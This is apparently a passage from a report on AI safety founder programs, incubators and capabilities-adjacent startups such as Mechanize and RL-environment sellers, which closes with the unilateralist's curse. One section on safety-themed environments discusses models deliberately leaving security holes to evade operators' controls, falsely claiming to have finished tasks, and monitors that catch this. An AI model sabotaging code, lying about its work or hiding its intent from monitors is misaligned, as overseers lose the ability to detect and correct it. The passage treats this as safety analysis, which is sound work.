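Programs that encourage founders also have to persuade people that AI safety matters, and some of those people will do the opposite of what the program intended. Adam Scholl spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, recruit at workshops on AI risk. His most obvious effect was on a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety but by the end had decided to work on it. A few months later, this person left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing so when Scholl described this in a reply to Kidd.

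Scholl calls this "paradoxical impact", by analogy with drugs that sometimes have the opposite of their usual effect. His favorite example is Fritz Haber, whose chemistry helped mass-produce fertilizer, explosives and chemical weapons, and who may have both saved and killed millions of people. Scholl thinks the risk is greatest when the impact comes through other people's careers. A recruiter might spend an hour with someone who then works for decades, and the recruiter has little idea what that person will do. The people who are easiest to persuade may also be the most easily confused about what would help.

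This is one person's memory of one participant, and Scholl guessed that the workshops did more good than harm. He thought their main failure was achieving too little. He could hardly imagine humanity surviving without people knowing about the problem, so he did not accept that publicizing it had left the world worse off.

Kidd replied that he estimated only about 2 percent of MATS alumni work on capabilities at frontier AI companies. About 80 percent work on AI safety, including 22 percent who do so at for-profit companies. On these figures, each person working on capabilities would have to do 40 times as much harm as each safety worker does good for the two groups to cancel out.

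That ratio depends on whether safety work at companies does good or harm. Habryka believes that safety researchers at frontier AI companies have set the field back, because their position has put pressure on many people to understate the danger. Kidd disagrees and would like more people to do safety work at Anthropic. If everyone in the 22 percent doing for-profit safety work did as much harm as a capabilities worker, 24 percent of alumni would be doing harm and 58 percent good, and the harm per person would need to be only about 2.4 times the good to cancel it out. This is an extreme assumption, since the for-profit group also includes people outside the frontier companies, but the 2 percent figure includes none of this group.

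Kidd's figures also count each person once, but a founder who moves to capabilities work can bring a whole team and its investors along, whereas an employee adds one worker to an AI company. So if a few of the alumni who cause harm were founders, the amount of harm could grow a great deal even if the share of alumni causing it stayed at 2 percent.

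## The case for a few closely supervised founders

If a few founders could do most of the harm, an incubator might do best to pick a small number of people, check their ideas carefully and stay involved while they get started. Two teams worked roughly this way and wrote about it. Jade Leung and two colleagues ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project from April 2020 to May 2021. Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group, had a team that looked for founders from April to December 2023. Both teams struggled to find people and ideas they trusted, and neither lasted much more than a year.

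### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project

Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future. Leung's team wanted to help start organizations that would improve that future, including groups working on AI, biological risks and the resilience of civilization. Open Philanthropy was the main funder. The team spent about $300,000 and two person-years.

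In June 2020 the team surveyed potential founders. More than 250 replied, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermist work and entrepreneurship. The team later interviewed 40 potential founders at length and reached a similar conclusion. It had promoted the survey only moderately, so it probably missed some good candidates.

That autumn, ten people joined a part-time fellowship. They came without fixed ideas and spent ten weeks, at about 16 hours a week, looking for one and testing it, with weekly coaching. One person dropped out and four others formed pairs, which left seven groups to pitch at the end. Five of the seven applied for seed funding of up to $100,000, and a panel of four evaluators made three offers:

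- Josh Jacobson got $53,000 for six months to study practical ways to protect people's lives and make them more productive, such as cleaner air and preparation for earthquakes or nuclear war.
- A team of two or more got an offer of $30,000 to spend three months exploring outreach for effective altruism, but chose other work.
- One person could have had $16,000 towards a career change, but found a job instead.

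Only Jacobson took the money, and none of the offers was for an AI safety organization. The panel offered $99,000 of the more than $300,000 it had available. The team explained that the funders didn't fully trust the fellows to make their ideas work alone, and preferred small grants with frequent check-ins. The team also admitted that it had been too enthusiastic about the fellows and hadn't fully challenged them on the limits of their expertise. People who coach founders every week may come to like them too much to judge them well, so close supervision probably works better when someone else makes the funding decisions.

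In spring 2021 the team tried starting from the ideas instead. It picked 15 that looked promising, found a respected "patron" to advise on each, and approached 50 possible founders. About a quarter of them applied to lead a project that someone else had thought of. But only one idea reached the stage where its patron evaluated candidates. Some patrons lost enthusiasm as they discussed the details, and other ideas needed more development or founder support than the team could promise.

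The team noticed that people were fairly easy to nudge towards particular ideas, "for better or worse". This makes matching easier, but it also lets program staff with poor judgement talk capable people into bad projects.

The project closed mainly because one founder left for another job, one went to graduate school, and the third didn't want to continue alone. The team thought some founders might have stayed if the work had seemed more promising.

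### Warnings to later incubators

Leung's team still thought the field needed more organizations and that someone should probably run an incubator, but they had several warnings for anyone who tried to run one.

The team argued against copying Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley accelerator that backs large numbers of startups. Y Combinator could draw on tens of thousands of entrepreneurs, while the team knew of only hundreds of potential longtermist founders and fewer than 20 existing startups. Longtermist ideas also tend to come from research and forecasting, whereas an ordinary startup can find out what customers want by selling to them. Like Cleo, the team also saw far more downside risk in these projects than in ordinary startups.

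The team also warned incubators not to encourage ideas their own staff hadn't vetted. Expert advice helps but isn't enough, because whether an idea is good almost always depends on who carries it out. An incubator's staff know both the idea and the applicant, so they are best placed to see when the two don't fit. The team therefore doubted that anyone without experience in AI safety could run a good AI incubator.

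Finally, it warned against encouraging people to take on ambitious projects they can't carry out well. Besides doing direct harm, a botched project can put others off working in the same area. The team thought most funders were already careful about this and worried more about founders who funded their own projects or went to less established funders. That worry is more relevant today because venture capital firms and newly rich donors have joined the few foundations that funded the field in 2021.

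Leung's team wanted several specialized programs instead of one broad incubator. It particularly liked the "foundry", in which people who know a field work out what organization it needs and then look for someone to lead it. It thought a funder would be an obvious choice to do this. Muehlhauser's team at Coefficient Giving now works in much this way, with far more money than Leung's team had.

### Was this too cautious?

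An1lam, who commented on the team's account, feared it would discourage people who ought to try. There would be less need for an incubator if plenty of people already had experience in both longtermist work and entrepreneurship. As far as An1lam knew, the philosopher Nick Bostrom hadn't founded anything similar before he started the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center on large-scale risks, and the founders of GiveWell and CEA were beginners too.

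An1lam accepted that downside risk is real but thought the team exaggerated it. Rather than refuse every project that might do harm, An1lam argued, funders should ask whether a project, or at least their whole set of projects, has positive expected value, meaning that the possible benefits exceed the possible harms when each is weighted by its probability.

Leung replied that she had started the project partly because she worried about too much caution. She wanted founders to demonstrate "thought, care, and consideration", not to avoid everything with a downside. She would support going ahead despite some remaining risks if a founder had thought about the risks for a reasonable time and found sensible ways to reduce them, and the expected value was still high. She expected most funders in effective altruism to agree. However, with so much at stake, she worried more about founders thinking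 too little about downside risk than too much. An1lam answered that the two of them agreed much more than they disagreed.

Leung's position seems right to me in principle but hard to apply.

A founder who describes the risks well may still be bad at avoiding them, and people who love their own project will tend to rate its expected value highly. An1lam's examples of successful beginners have the same weakness as Nanda's examples of experienced founders, since both leave out the failures.

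Another commenter, who had warned about accidental harm, mostly sided with An1lam. This commenter cared less about preventing all damage than about being able to shut down projects that turn out to be harmful. Founders who take someone's money and advice are more likely to listen when that person tells them to stop. This is a good argument for close supervision, but it only works if the harm is visible early and stops when the project does. As the commenter acknowledged, it doesn't cover projects that do great damage from the start.

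### Rethink Priorities' search for founders

The Existential Security Team at Rethink Priorities had four full-time members, who were fairly junior generalists. With some help from colleagues, they put about 2.5 staff-years into incubation during 2023. Ben Snodin, who led the team, published his reflections at the end of that period and stressed that he held most of them with low confidence.

The team collected around 300 ideas, considered 19 seriously, and looked for founders for four. One search produced founders, who were due to start work in January 2024 on preparing university students for careers in US policy on extreme AI risks. The team also started an AI advocacy project that it ran itself. Snodin estimated that five people with similar skills could launch about two new projects a year.

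Snodin gave three main reasons for stopping, the most important of which was funding. Funders set a higher bar than he had expected, took longer to reply, and were particularly skeptical of incubation. Some weren't sure the field needed more projects rather than better versions of existing ones. Others doubted that founders do well with other people's ideas, or that this team could find exceptional founders. Snodin also thought new projects were less valuable when existing ones were short of money.

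Another reason was that AI projects were hard to incubate. The team first considered all risks to humanity's survival, then narrowed its search to AI because growing public concern seemed to make progress easier. But few of the AI projects had a product or quick feedback, so ordinary startup experience was less useful. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it. They also needed a strong motivation to reduce extreme risks, because the projects had an "unusually high potential to be net harmful". The team had hoped to recruit experienced entrepreneurs who were new to effective altruism, but they now seemed a poor fit. The risk of doing harm therefore limited the program's output at the recruitment stage.

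Finally, there were fewer strong founders than Snodin had expected. He was especially unsure about this. The team had run only one full search and couldn't offer candidates much financial security, which may have put off the most experienced.

At least once, a fairly thorough check suggested a gap in an area that the team later found was crowded. The team also learned that many of its ideas needed an existing organization rather than a new one to take them on. Rethink Priorities decided to look at running more projects in-house, where a new project has experienced managers from the start and is easier to close.

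Snodin expected funding to improve within one or two years, and it has, although some of the growth has gone to established groups. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI obtained that sum in commitments in 2025 alone. A team that tried the same thing today could probably pay founders properly, which might bring in better candidates but wouldn't give them experience of AI safety.

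### Few founders and slow progress

Both teams found that suitable founders and well-developed ideas were rare. This supports being selective, but how rare they look depends on how strict a team's standards are. Neither account compares the people the team chose with those it passed over, so nobody can tell how many of the others would have done well. Looking back, Leung's team wasn't sure it had the right background, and Snodin thought his team knew less about AI than about some other risks. A more expert team might have found more ideas worth pursuing and recognized more people who could lead them.

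The method is also slow. At the rate Snodin estimated, a team of five would need ten years to fill twenty gaps. That pace is hard to accept for anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years, unless several such teams work at once or the few organizations they start are unusually good. Close supervision also takes time from experienced people, who are already scarce.

Neither team observed harm. Together they produced one funded individual and one new project that was about to start, and both accounts appeared too early to show how these turned out. The two pilots are evidence that good founders are hard to find. The teams' warnings that bad founders do damage may well be right, but they rest on reasoning and on conversations with funders and experts.

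### What became of the Catalyze organizations

Catalyze Impact's first cohort of eleven organizations is a somewhat larger sample. Catalyze's original funding proposal, *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, set these targets: at least 30 percent of the organizations would each raise more than $1 million within a year, and the cohort would present good research, for example four or more papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years. Those targets were for a $635,000 program, but by mid-2024 Catalyze had raised only about $130,000 and was planning a modified version.

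Catalyze also listed risks in its proposal. It saw a medium to high chance that many of its organizations would fail to have a big impact, and a medium chance that the program would take up time that talented people could have spent better elsewhere. It thought the program was unlikely to accidentally help an organization that advanced AI capabilities more than safety.

Ryan Kidd, who gave the incubator Catalyze an early grant, was concerned about this last risk and about whether there was enough senior research talent for many new research organizations. He advised Catalyze to run a small trial before investing in a large program, and to consider the founders' values and how their projects would affect AI capabilities. Kidd wants many more founders, but his advice to Catalyze was close to what Leung's team recommended.

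Catalyze's final report on the pilot and the founders' own pages give later news of five of the eleven organizations:

| Organization | Money sought in early 2025 | Later news |
|---|---|---|
| Luthien | $500,000 | Raised about $190,000; its founder now runs another organization |
| Lyra Research | $100,000 | Merged into Coordinal Research, which raised $110,000 |
| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed company | $400,000 | Merged into Coordinal Research |
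| Wiser Human | $400,000 | Raised $15,000 |
| AI Leadership Collective | $264,000 | A co-founder reports seed funding for a communications project |

When Catalyze introduced the cohort, it announced that the first four were seeking $1.4 million between them. They had raised about $315,000 by the final report, which came only months after the program ended, so they may have raised more since. Most of what Luthien raised was a single $150,000 grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, intended to get it started and attract other donors.

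Some of these organizations changed considerably. The AI Leadership Collective had planned a fellowship for employees of frontier AI companies, but its co-founder Cecilia Callas now describes her work as AI safety communications. Jai Dhyani founded Luthien, a free open-source platform for AI control, which he now describes as a past project. He has since started Separatrix, which aims for humans and AI systems to cooperate to avoid catastrophe. It isn't clear whether anyone else has continued Luthien. Changes like these are normal for young organizations and may be improvements, but they limit how much an incubator can achieve by vetting ideas at the start.

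The final report gives no update on the other six organizations (TamperSec, Netholabs, More Light, Live Theory, Anchor Research and Aintelope). It gives three "promising" organizations as examples, so the cohort as a whole has probably done less well than those three.

By March 2026 Catalyze had incubated about 15 organizations, and most of them had raised six or seven figures, according to a copy of its program page in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. Six figures could mean $100,000, so these numbers don't show whether Catalyze met its $1 million target. They also don't show how many of the organizations have closed. Catalyze had also moved towards one-on-one support tailored to each founder, which is closer to what supporters of careful supervision want than a large cohort.

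At the end of the in-person phase, 85 percent of participants told Catalyze that the pilot had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Leung's experience is a reason to be careful with such ratings. The three existing startups she advised found her help very useful, but she thought it had mostly brought forward discussions they would have had anyway. The evidence that the program made a difference is stronger for Coordinal, because its founders formed their team during the program and one of them said he couldn't imagine the organization existing otherwise.

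None of these figures measures harm. Suppose that one organization in fourteen does serious harm, which is the rate at which the good and the harm canceled out in the earlier example with invented numbers. A group of 15 would then have about a one in three chance of containing no harmful organizations, since (13/14)^15 is about 0.33. An incubator would need around 40 organizations to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one harmful one. So even if no organization from Catalyze had done serious harm, the underlying rate of harm could still be high enough to cancel out the good.

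Even a much larger sample would help only if someone could recognize the harm. Coordinal Research builds tools that automate parts of AI safety research, and similar tools could speed up work on making AI more powerful. It plans to keep its core system private and give access only to safety researchers it has vetted, while publishing the system's papers, benchmarks and code. Whether Coordinal does more harm than good could depend on how well those limits hold, and nobody can judge that from its fundraising total.

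## Startups that speed up AI capabilities

Much other safety work is, like Coordinal's, capabilities-adjacent, meaning that the people doing it present it as safety work, or something close to it, but it could also make AI systems more capable. Critics worry about this because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control advanced AI. Hardly anyone denies that some safety-minded founders end up advancing AI, but people disagree about how often this happens and how much one more startup matters when so many companies are already trying to build more powerful systems.

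### How it happens

The simplest way for a safety startup to end up speeding up capabilities is by selling what its customers want. Frontier AI companies have more money to spend on improving models than almost anyone else, and they pay for whatever makes their products better. A founder might start by selling them a tool that catches a model's false statements. If a customer then offers ten times as much for help getting the model to finish longer tasks, the founder has to either turn down most of the startup's possible income or start working on capabilities. TamperSec faces less of this pressure because its product, a box that guards a server, doesn't make the model on that server more capable.

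Investors can push a startup the same way. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought it was very hard to come up with safety ideas that venture capitalists would fund, and expected that founders who tried would settle on ideas that sounded nice but were useless. Kidd replied that he liked some for-profit safety startups, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, and probably disliked others, such as Softmax. The commenter was mainly worried about wasted effort, but investors also need the company to grow, and selling to AI companies may be the quickest way to do that.

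Tests that show where an AI model fails can also be used to improve it. An RL environment, the kind of simulated task that Habryka expects many young founders to sell, consists of an instruction, a computer system to work in, and an automatic grader. A test of what a model can do often has the same parts. A developer can read the scores to learn where the model fails, or use them in training to make the model better at the task. Mechanize, a startup that sells these environments, describes the work in its job advertisement *Software Engineering Intern* as exposing models' failures and helping them improve. If a safety group publishes a hard test of AI agents' abilities, it can't easily stop developers from training on it or on something similar.

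Finally, staff may leave a safety research group to start companies that speed up capabilities. Someone who has spent years measuring what AI systems can't yet do is well placed to help them do it. The group's own work may have been harmless, and the group usually has no say in what former staff do next. A funder can ask about a startup's customers before making a grant, but it can't vet a company that an employee will found years later.

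### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The record of safety-minded founders looks very different depending on which organizations you count. When Kidd called for more founders, Habryka asked whether the central examples of AI safety founders weren't the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd answered that he was thinking of groups like Redwood Research, Apollo and METR, which measures what AI agents can do.

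Worry about an existing AI company has twice helped to create another one that competed with it. According to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026), Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million. Legg still leads technical AGI safety teams there, while Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division. OpenAI's founders started it as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they feared what would happen if Google alone controlled AGI. In 2021, a group of OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic, intending to put more weight on safety.

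Some people in the field conclude that fieldbuilding has probably done more harm than good so far. Efforts to interest people in the risks from AI also convinced them that AI would be enormously important, and some of them went on to found or join these three companies. If fieldbuilding is responsible for the companies, the harm they did by speeding up AI and leaving less time for safety work could outweigh everything else fieldbuilding achieved.

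The usual reply is that anyone who counts the harms this broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The same movement produced most of the wider effort against catastrophic risks from AI. It also has a long public record of worrying about the problem for altruistic reasons, and people now draw on its ideas when deciding what to do about AI. Without it, powerful AI might have come somewhat later, but the world would have understood the dangers less well when it came. People who make this reply also doubt that the companies sped up AI enough to prevent much useful preparation.

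The two sides disagree about how much sooner the movement made powerful AI arrive and how much sooner it made serious work on the risks start. If AI arrived two years earlier but safety work started ten years earlier, the world would have eight more years to prepare. If AI arrived five years earlier and safety work started only three years earlier, the world would have two fewer. Nobody knows either number, and early years of preparation may be worth less than later ones, because researchers can learn more once they have advanced systems to study. Even some people who reject the strong conclusion find it plausible that fieldbuilding has been net-negative if you count the three companies.

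Habryka doubts that a frontier AI company run by people who worry about safety makes safer models. In late 2025 he wrote that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was basically as aligned as Anthropic's models and as likely to stay safe if its developers made it vastly more intelligent. If he is right, Anthropic's founding may have sped up AI without making models much safer. Kidd thought Anthropic's safety work had some value, and wanted more people doing such work both there and on Kimi. Habryka gave no test results to support his comparison. Two models could also behave alike because one developer learned from the other's published methods, so the similarity wouldn't prove that the safety work was useless.

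For founder programs, whether fieldbuilding has done more good than harm over the last fifteen years may matter less than how programs differ. Some mostly send people into jobs that give them incentives to build more powerful AI or to gain power themselves. Others put people in positions where their main incentive is to help everyone else understand what is happening. A founder program can choose which of these it does.

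A program is unlikely to produce the next Anthropic, but starting with little money doesn't rule that out. Observer reports that DeepMind started with $1.85 million from the venture capital firm Founders Fund, far below Hobbhahn's $50 million threshold and less than Project Tailwind now offers just to develop an idea. Training a leading model costs far more today, so a new company would need much more money before it could compete. But later investors and DeepMind's buyer supplied the money it needed to grow, so Founders Fund couldn't have kept it small by limiting its own investment.

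One of Kidd's commenters thought encouraging safety founders might reduce this risk. The commenter's impression was that Elon Musk turned to building powerful AI largely because it brought founders more status than safety work did. If other ambitious people think the same way, giving safety founders more recognition could keep some of those people from starting AI companies. But this argument relies on a guess about one man's motives, and Anthropic's founders got plenty of recognition for both building powerful AI and working on safety.

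### Mechanize

Habryka's next example after the three big companies was Mechanize, a startup in San Francisco. Its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had all worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). "Our goal is to fully automate work," Besiroglu said in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

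On its website, Mechanize describes itself as a software company that builds RL environments and sells them to the leading AI companies. The environments imitate ordinary software work, such as adding a feature, reorganizing a large codebase or tracking down a bug. Mechanize doesn't train models and has no plans for consumer products. It wants to automate software engineering first and eventually all valuable work in the economy.

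Mechanize also sells tests for AI models. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), Mechanize released a test in May 2026 that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write from scratch a program that imitates Nintendo's old Game Boy Advance handheld console. Mechanize's reason was that public tests sometimes overestimate or underestimate how well models can program. A safety researcher could give the same reason for building such a test.

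Mechanize quickly became valuable. Early in 2026 it announced raising $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. By August it was negotiating a deal with Google worth more than $1.5 billion, as Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) reported, citing Business Insider. Google would get a non-exclusive license to the technology and take on some of the staff. The whole company had about 35 people, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026).

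Google had completed a deal for Mechanize's staff by September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), another Chinese report based on Business Insider. Besiroglu, who helped found a group that measures AI progress, has worked at Google DeepMind since August, and more than a dozen engineers reportedly followed him. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive. IT之家 gave the sum discussed earlier but no final price. It said that those who moved mainly work on a middle stage of training, and that programming was a weak point of some recent Google models.

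Mechanize's founders left a research group to work on capabilities. They announced that aim at the start and never presented the company as safety work, so it is a poor example of a safety startup that drifted. The investors on its website are people from the technology world, such as Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. None of the founder programs is listed. The case is therefore better evidence of what can happen when a field trains people to understand AI progress than of what happens when an incubator encourages them to found something.

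### Do safety-themed environments help?

Other founders might sell RL environments that train models to behave better. Habryka guessed, without confidence, that this would make things largely worse, but he was fairly confident that it wouldn't make them much better. Another researcher in the same discussion thought that the environments would do more good than harm, but that people with a deep understanding of AI safety could usually find something better to do.

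The researcher's main argument was that better-behaved models make serious misconduct easier to detect. Today's models often write insecure code by mistake. If a model did it on purpose, to get around its operators' controls, an investigator would probably take it for another mistake. Suppose a model leaves 100 security holes by accident and one on purpose. If someone finds one of the holes, there is about a 1 percent chance that it is the deliberate one. If training cuts the accidental holes to four, the chance rises to 20 percent.

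The same applies to lying. Models often claim to have finished a task when they haven't, so a monitor that raised the alarm at every lie would go off constantly. If models told fewer trivial lies, developers could make their monitors more sensitive. The researcher was less certain about two other benefits, but suspected that some of this training would reduce real misalignment, at least in models that aren't yet far more capable than people, and thought that more honest models might be more useful for safety research.

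All of this depends on training that removes the accidents without teaching the model to hide what it does deliberately. The researcher recognized part of this problem and wanted developers to avoid training that suppresses signs of bad intent in a model's written reasoning, as well as environments that make models much more aware of their situation.

The main downside the researcher saw was that better-behaved models would make AI companies look more competent and less dangerous than they are, and some early accidents that would have warned the public might not happen. But the companies would probably build the environments that most improved their image anyway. After an accident, they could also say that a bit more safety training would have prevented it, and people might well believe them. The researcher expected that with good safety training there would be fewer warnings, but people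 would learn more from each. This expectation rested on a fairly optimistic view that there is a better than even chance that ordinary safety methods, done well, will be enough to produce AI systems that are more competent than people and safe enough to help align their successors.

Habryka replied that he could imagine environments that help, and was interested in some related to monitoring, but he expected most of them to serve as general training data that makes models more capable. His example was an environment in which a model learns to navigate Wikipedia. The founder would pitch it as a way to reduce hallucinations (things the model makes up), but Habryka considered it a straightforward boost to capabilities.

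The researcher and Habryka could both be right, because the researcher was describing what a well-chosen environment could do, while Habryka was predicting what founders would sell. What a model learns from an environment depends largely on what the grader rewards. Rewarding the model for passing more software tests mostly trains it to program, while penalizing it for falsely claiming to have passed them trains honesty about results. Customers want both, but they can tell much more easily whether a model has become a better programmer, so a startup that needs sales will be tempted to offer more training in programming. The training records that could show how AI companies use such products are mostly private.

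### Two startups and 150 organizations

Kidd argued that the problem is rare. He knew of only two startups selling RL data that had come out of the AI safety field, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. To cancel out the good those organizations do, each startup would have to do about 75 times as much harm as the average organization does good, which seems like a lot for two small suppliers.

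However, the count is too narrow to support much optimism. Kidd was sure that other startups had set back AI safety, but he left them out. He also left out the three frontier AI companies, any one of which could plausibly outweigh all 150 organizations in either direction. Many of the 150 are nonprofits with nothing to sell to AI companies. For an incubator of software startups, the relevant rate is the share of businesses from the field that end up working on capabilities, which could be much higher.

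People also disagree about which organizations are good. Kidd was particularly excited about seven that Halcyon Futures had helped to launch, including Goodfire and Transluce. Habryka was much more pessimistic about them and offered to bet on how they would turn out after five years, as judged by a small panel of trusted outsiders. Someone in the discussion was excited about two of them, quite negative about one, and neutral or confused about the rest. Another person's count of harmful organizations might therefore differ a lot from Kidd's, even with the same list.

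Habryka mainly objected that Kidd had counted too early. Selling RL environments had only just become very profitable, so few founders had had time to try it. He offered to bet that there would be many more such startups within one to two years.

He was right that the business would grow. In March 2026 Deeptune, which builds "training gyms" for AI agents, raised $43 million (Fortune, 2026). Its environments simulate the daily work of accountants, customer support staff and software engineers. The data company Mercor, whose chief executive had invested in that round, bought Deeptune in July, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. The same month, Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reported that the backers of Bespoke Labs, another seller, included people inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The latest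 to raise money is Plato, which builds simulated workplaces and raised $16 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. Its investors include Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder.

There may be many smaller startups that sell reinforcement learning environments. Y Combinator (2026) listed 27 reinforcement learning startups it had funded, though not all of them sell environments. For example, Carrot Labs builds specialized language models for businesses.

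None of this shows that more of these startups now come from AI safety. The reports describe the newer firms as ordinary technology companies, and nobody seems to have repeated Kidd's count. Habryka's two-year prediction was about founders from the safety field and runs until late 2027. For now, the evidence supports his explanation of why the count was low better than his prediction.

### When one more startup changes little

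The growth of the market also supports Kidd's main defense, that one more startup rarely changes much. If a founder decides not to sell RL environments, AI companies will buy them from someone else.

A startup that enters a crowded market can add much less to AI capabilities work than its own sales suggest. Suppose twenty similar firms sell 5 units of training material each, 100 in all. A new firm also sells 5 units, but four of those replace sales by its rivals, so the total rises by only 1, to 101. Several well-funded companies now sell similar products, so a founder who joins them in late 2026 probably speeds up AI less than one who started two years earlier. The same reasoning applies to fieldbuilding. So many people now work on AI for reasons unrelated to its risks that a recruitment program is likely to speed up progress less than similar efforts did when DeepMind was new.

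The argument is much weaker for a company that starts something new. Other people see from its first customers and profits that the business works, and they start competitors. Mechanize has also published free essays such as "How to fully automate software engineering". If those essays persuaded AI companies to spend more on this kind of training, Mechanize is partly responsible for some of its rivals' later sales.

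It also fails when a startup has people who are hard to replace. Google would have been paying about $43 million per employee for Mechanize ($1.5 billion for a company of 35), and only some of them were going to move. Google presumably wouldn't have considered that price if it could have hired equally good people elsewhere in a few weeks. But the price reflects what the team was worth to Google rather than how much it speeds up AI overall. Mechanize already sold to several leading companies, so part of the deal may only have moved the team's help from Google's rivals to Google. Kidd wondered whether Mechanize and Calaveras might be exceptions to his rule.

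A new frontier AI company is another exception, as Kidd said from the start. He gave the example of a company the size of Mistral, a French developer. Such a company can do harm even if its models add little, because competitors may release their own models sooner and test them less.

Whom the startup hires also matters. Hiring engineers who would otherwise have built much the same thing for a rival has little effect on capabilities, but if the founder hires safety researchers, the safety field may lose their work, even if the market is crowded.

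Replaceability reduces the benefits of a startup as well as the harm. If someone else would have sold the same environments anyway, the founder can't claim credit for making models more honest. The researcher who defended safety-themed environments saw a smaller benefit that would remain. If less experienced people build them, people who understand AI safety better might be free to do more valuable work.

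A founder program also has to consider its founders' combined effect. Each of a hundred founders might be right that their startup adds only 1% to the total, but a program that persuaded them all to start could have helped double it. The increase would probably be smaller, since the new startups would take customers from one another. Still, "it would have happened anyway" is a weaker defense for a program that encourages many people to enter the same business than it is for a single founder.

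## Mistakes and unilateral action in sensitive areas

One more seller of RL environments may change little, but in some areas of AI safety a single small organization can do irreversible damage. It might publish something dangerous that others had chosen to keep quiet, or make a mistake in work that everyone wanted it to do. Founders can avoid many bad decisions by consulting others before they act, but this does much less to prevent mistakes in the work itself, which take skill and careful checking to avoid.

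### How the unilateralist's curse works

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of the unilateralist's curse. When each of many people can take an action alone, it happens if just one of them thinks it is a good idea, even if all the others decide against it.

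This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. Suppose an action would make the world worse, with a true value of −1. Each person who could take it estimates its value and acts only if the estimate is positive. The errors in these estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

A person goes ahead if their error is greater than 1, since only then does −1 plus the error come out positive. The probability of this is p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16, where Φ(1) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below one standard deviation above the mean. Each person therefore holds back with probability 0.84, and all N of them hold back with probability 0.84^N. The probability that at least one goes ahead is:

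P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This probability is 0.58 for five people and 0.82 for ten. So if a founder program raises the number of people able to take a harmful action from five to ten, the action becomes much more likely, even if the newcomers judge it as well as the others do. If the newcomers' errors are typically twice as large, the probability rises to 0.93.

The curse matters most for actions that reasonable people could disagree about. If the true value were −3 instead of −1, the chance that any of ten people would go ahead would be only about 1 percent.

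### How well this describes founders

The calculation assumes that one person can cause the whole effect alone, as with releasing rabbits or publishing a secret. Most new organizations contribute only part of an effect, as a sixth evaluation company would by adding its work to that of the other five. The field can end up with too few such companies as easily as too many.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. People who go through the same training programs and read the same forums will tend to make the same mistakes. This table gives the chance that at least one person takes the action worth −1, depending on how much of their error they share:

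| People able to act | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

Adding people makes no difference if everyone makes exactly the same error, but shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If five people with independent errors average their estimates and act on the result, the chance of going ahead falls from 16 percent to about 1 percent. It falls only to about 10 percent if they share half the variance in their errors, and not at all if they all make the same error. A founder who wants a useful check should therefore ask someone with a different background rather than five friends from the same cohort.

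When any one person can stop a project, the bias is instead toward inaction. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. If an action is worth +1 and each of five people can block it, the chance that someone wrongly does so is again 58 percent. A field will lose many good projects if one respected person's objection is enough to stop them.

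### Several funders

Most new organizations need funding. If all the money came from one careful funder, that funder could turn down a bad project however many founders proposed it. But if several funders decide independently and any of them can pay for the whole project, the curse remains, because the most optimistic funder decides whether the project happens. A project worth −1 has a 16 percent chance of getting past one funder and a 58 percent chance of getting past at least one of five, if funders make the same kind of errors as before.

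Funders could prevent some of this by telling one another why they turned a project down, but they often don't. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, an account from inside EA Funds, reports that other funders often don't think to ask whether EA Funds has already rejected a project. Writing up the reasons takes time and can cause offense. Some promising applicants might not apply if they expected a funder to pass on its criticisms. One funder's mistaken rejection could also lead all the others to reject the project.

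Approvals can spread in the same way. Manifund lets individual grantmakers hand out money on their own judgement, and writes in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that its early grants give "strong signals to other funders". Its example is the team that became the research organization Timaeus, which later received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund thinks the team would probably have got this money anyway. But if the first grant comes from the funder who most overestimates a project, others may take it as evidence that the project is good.

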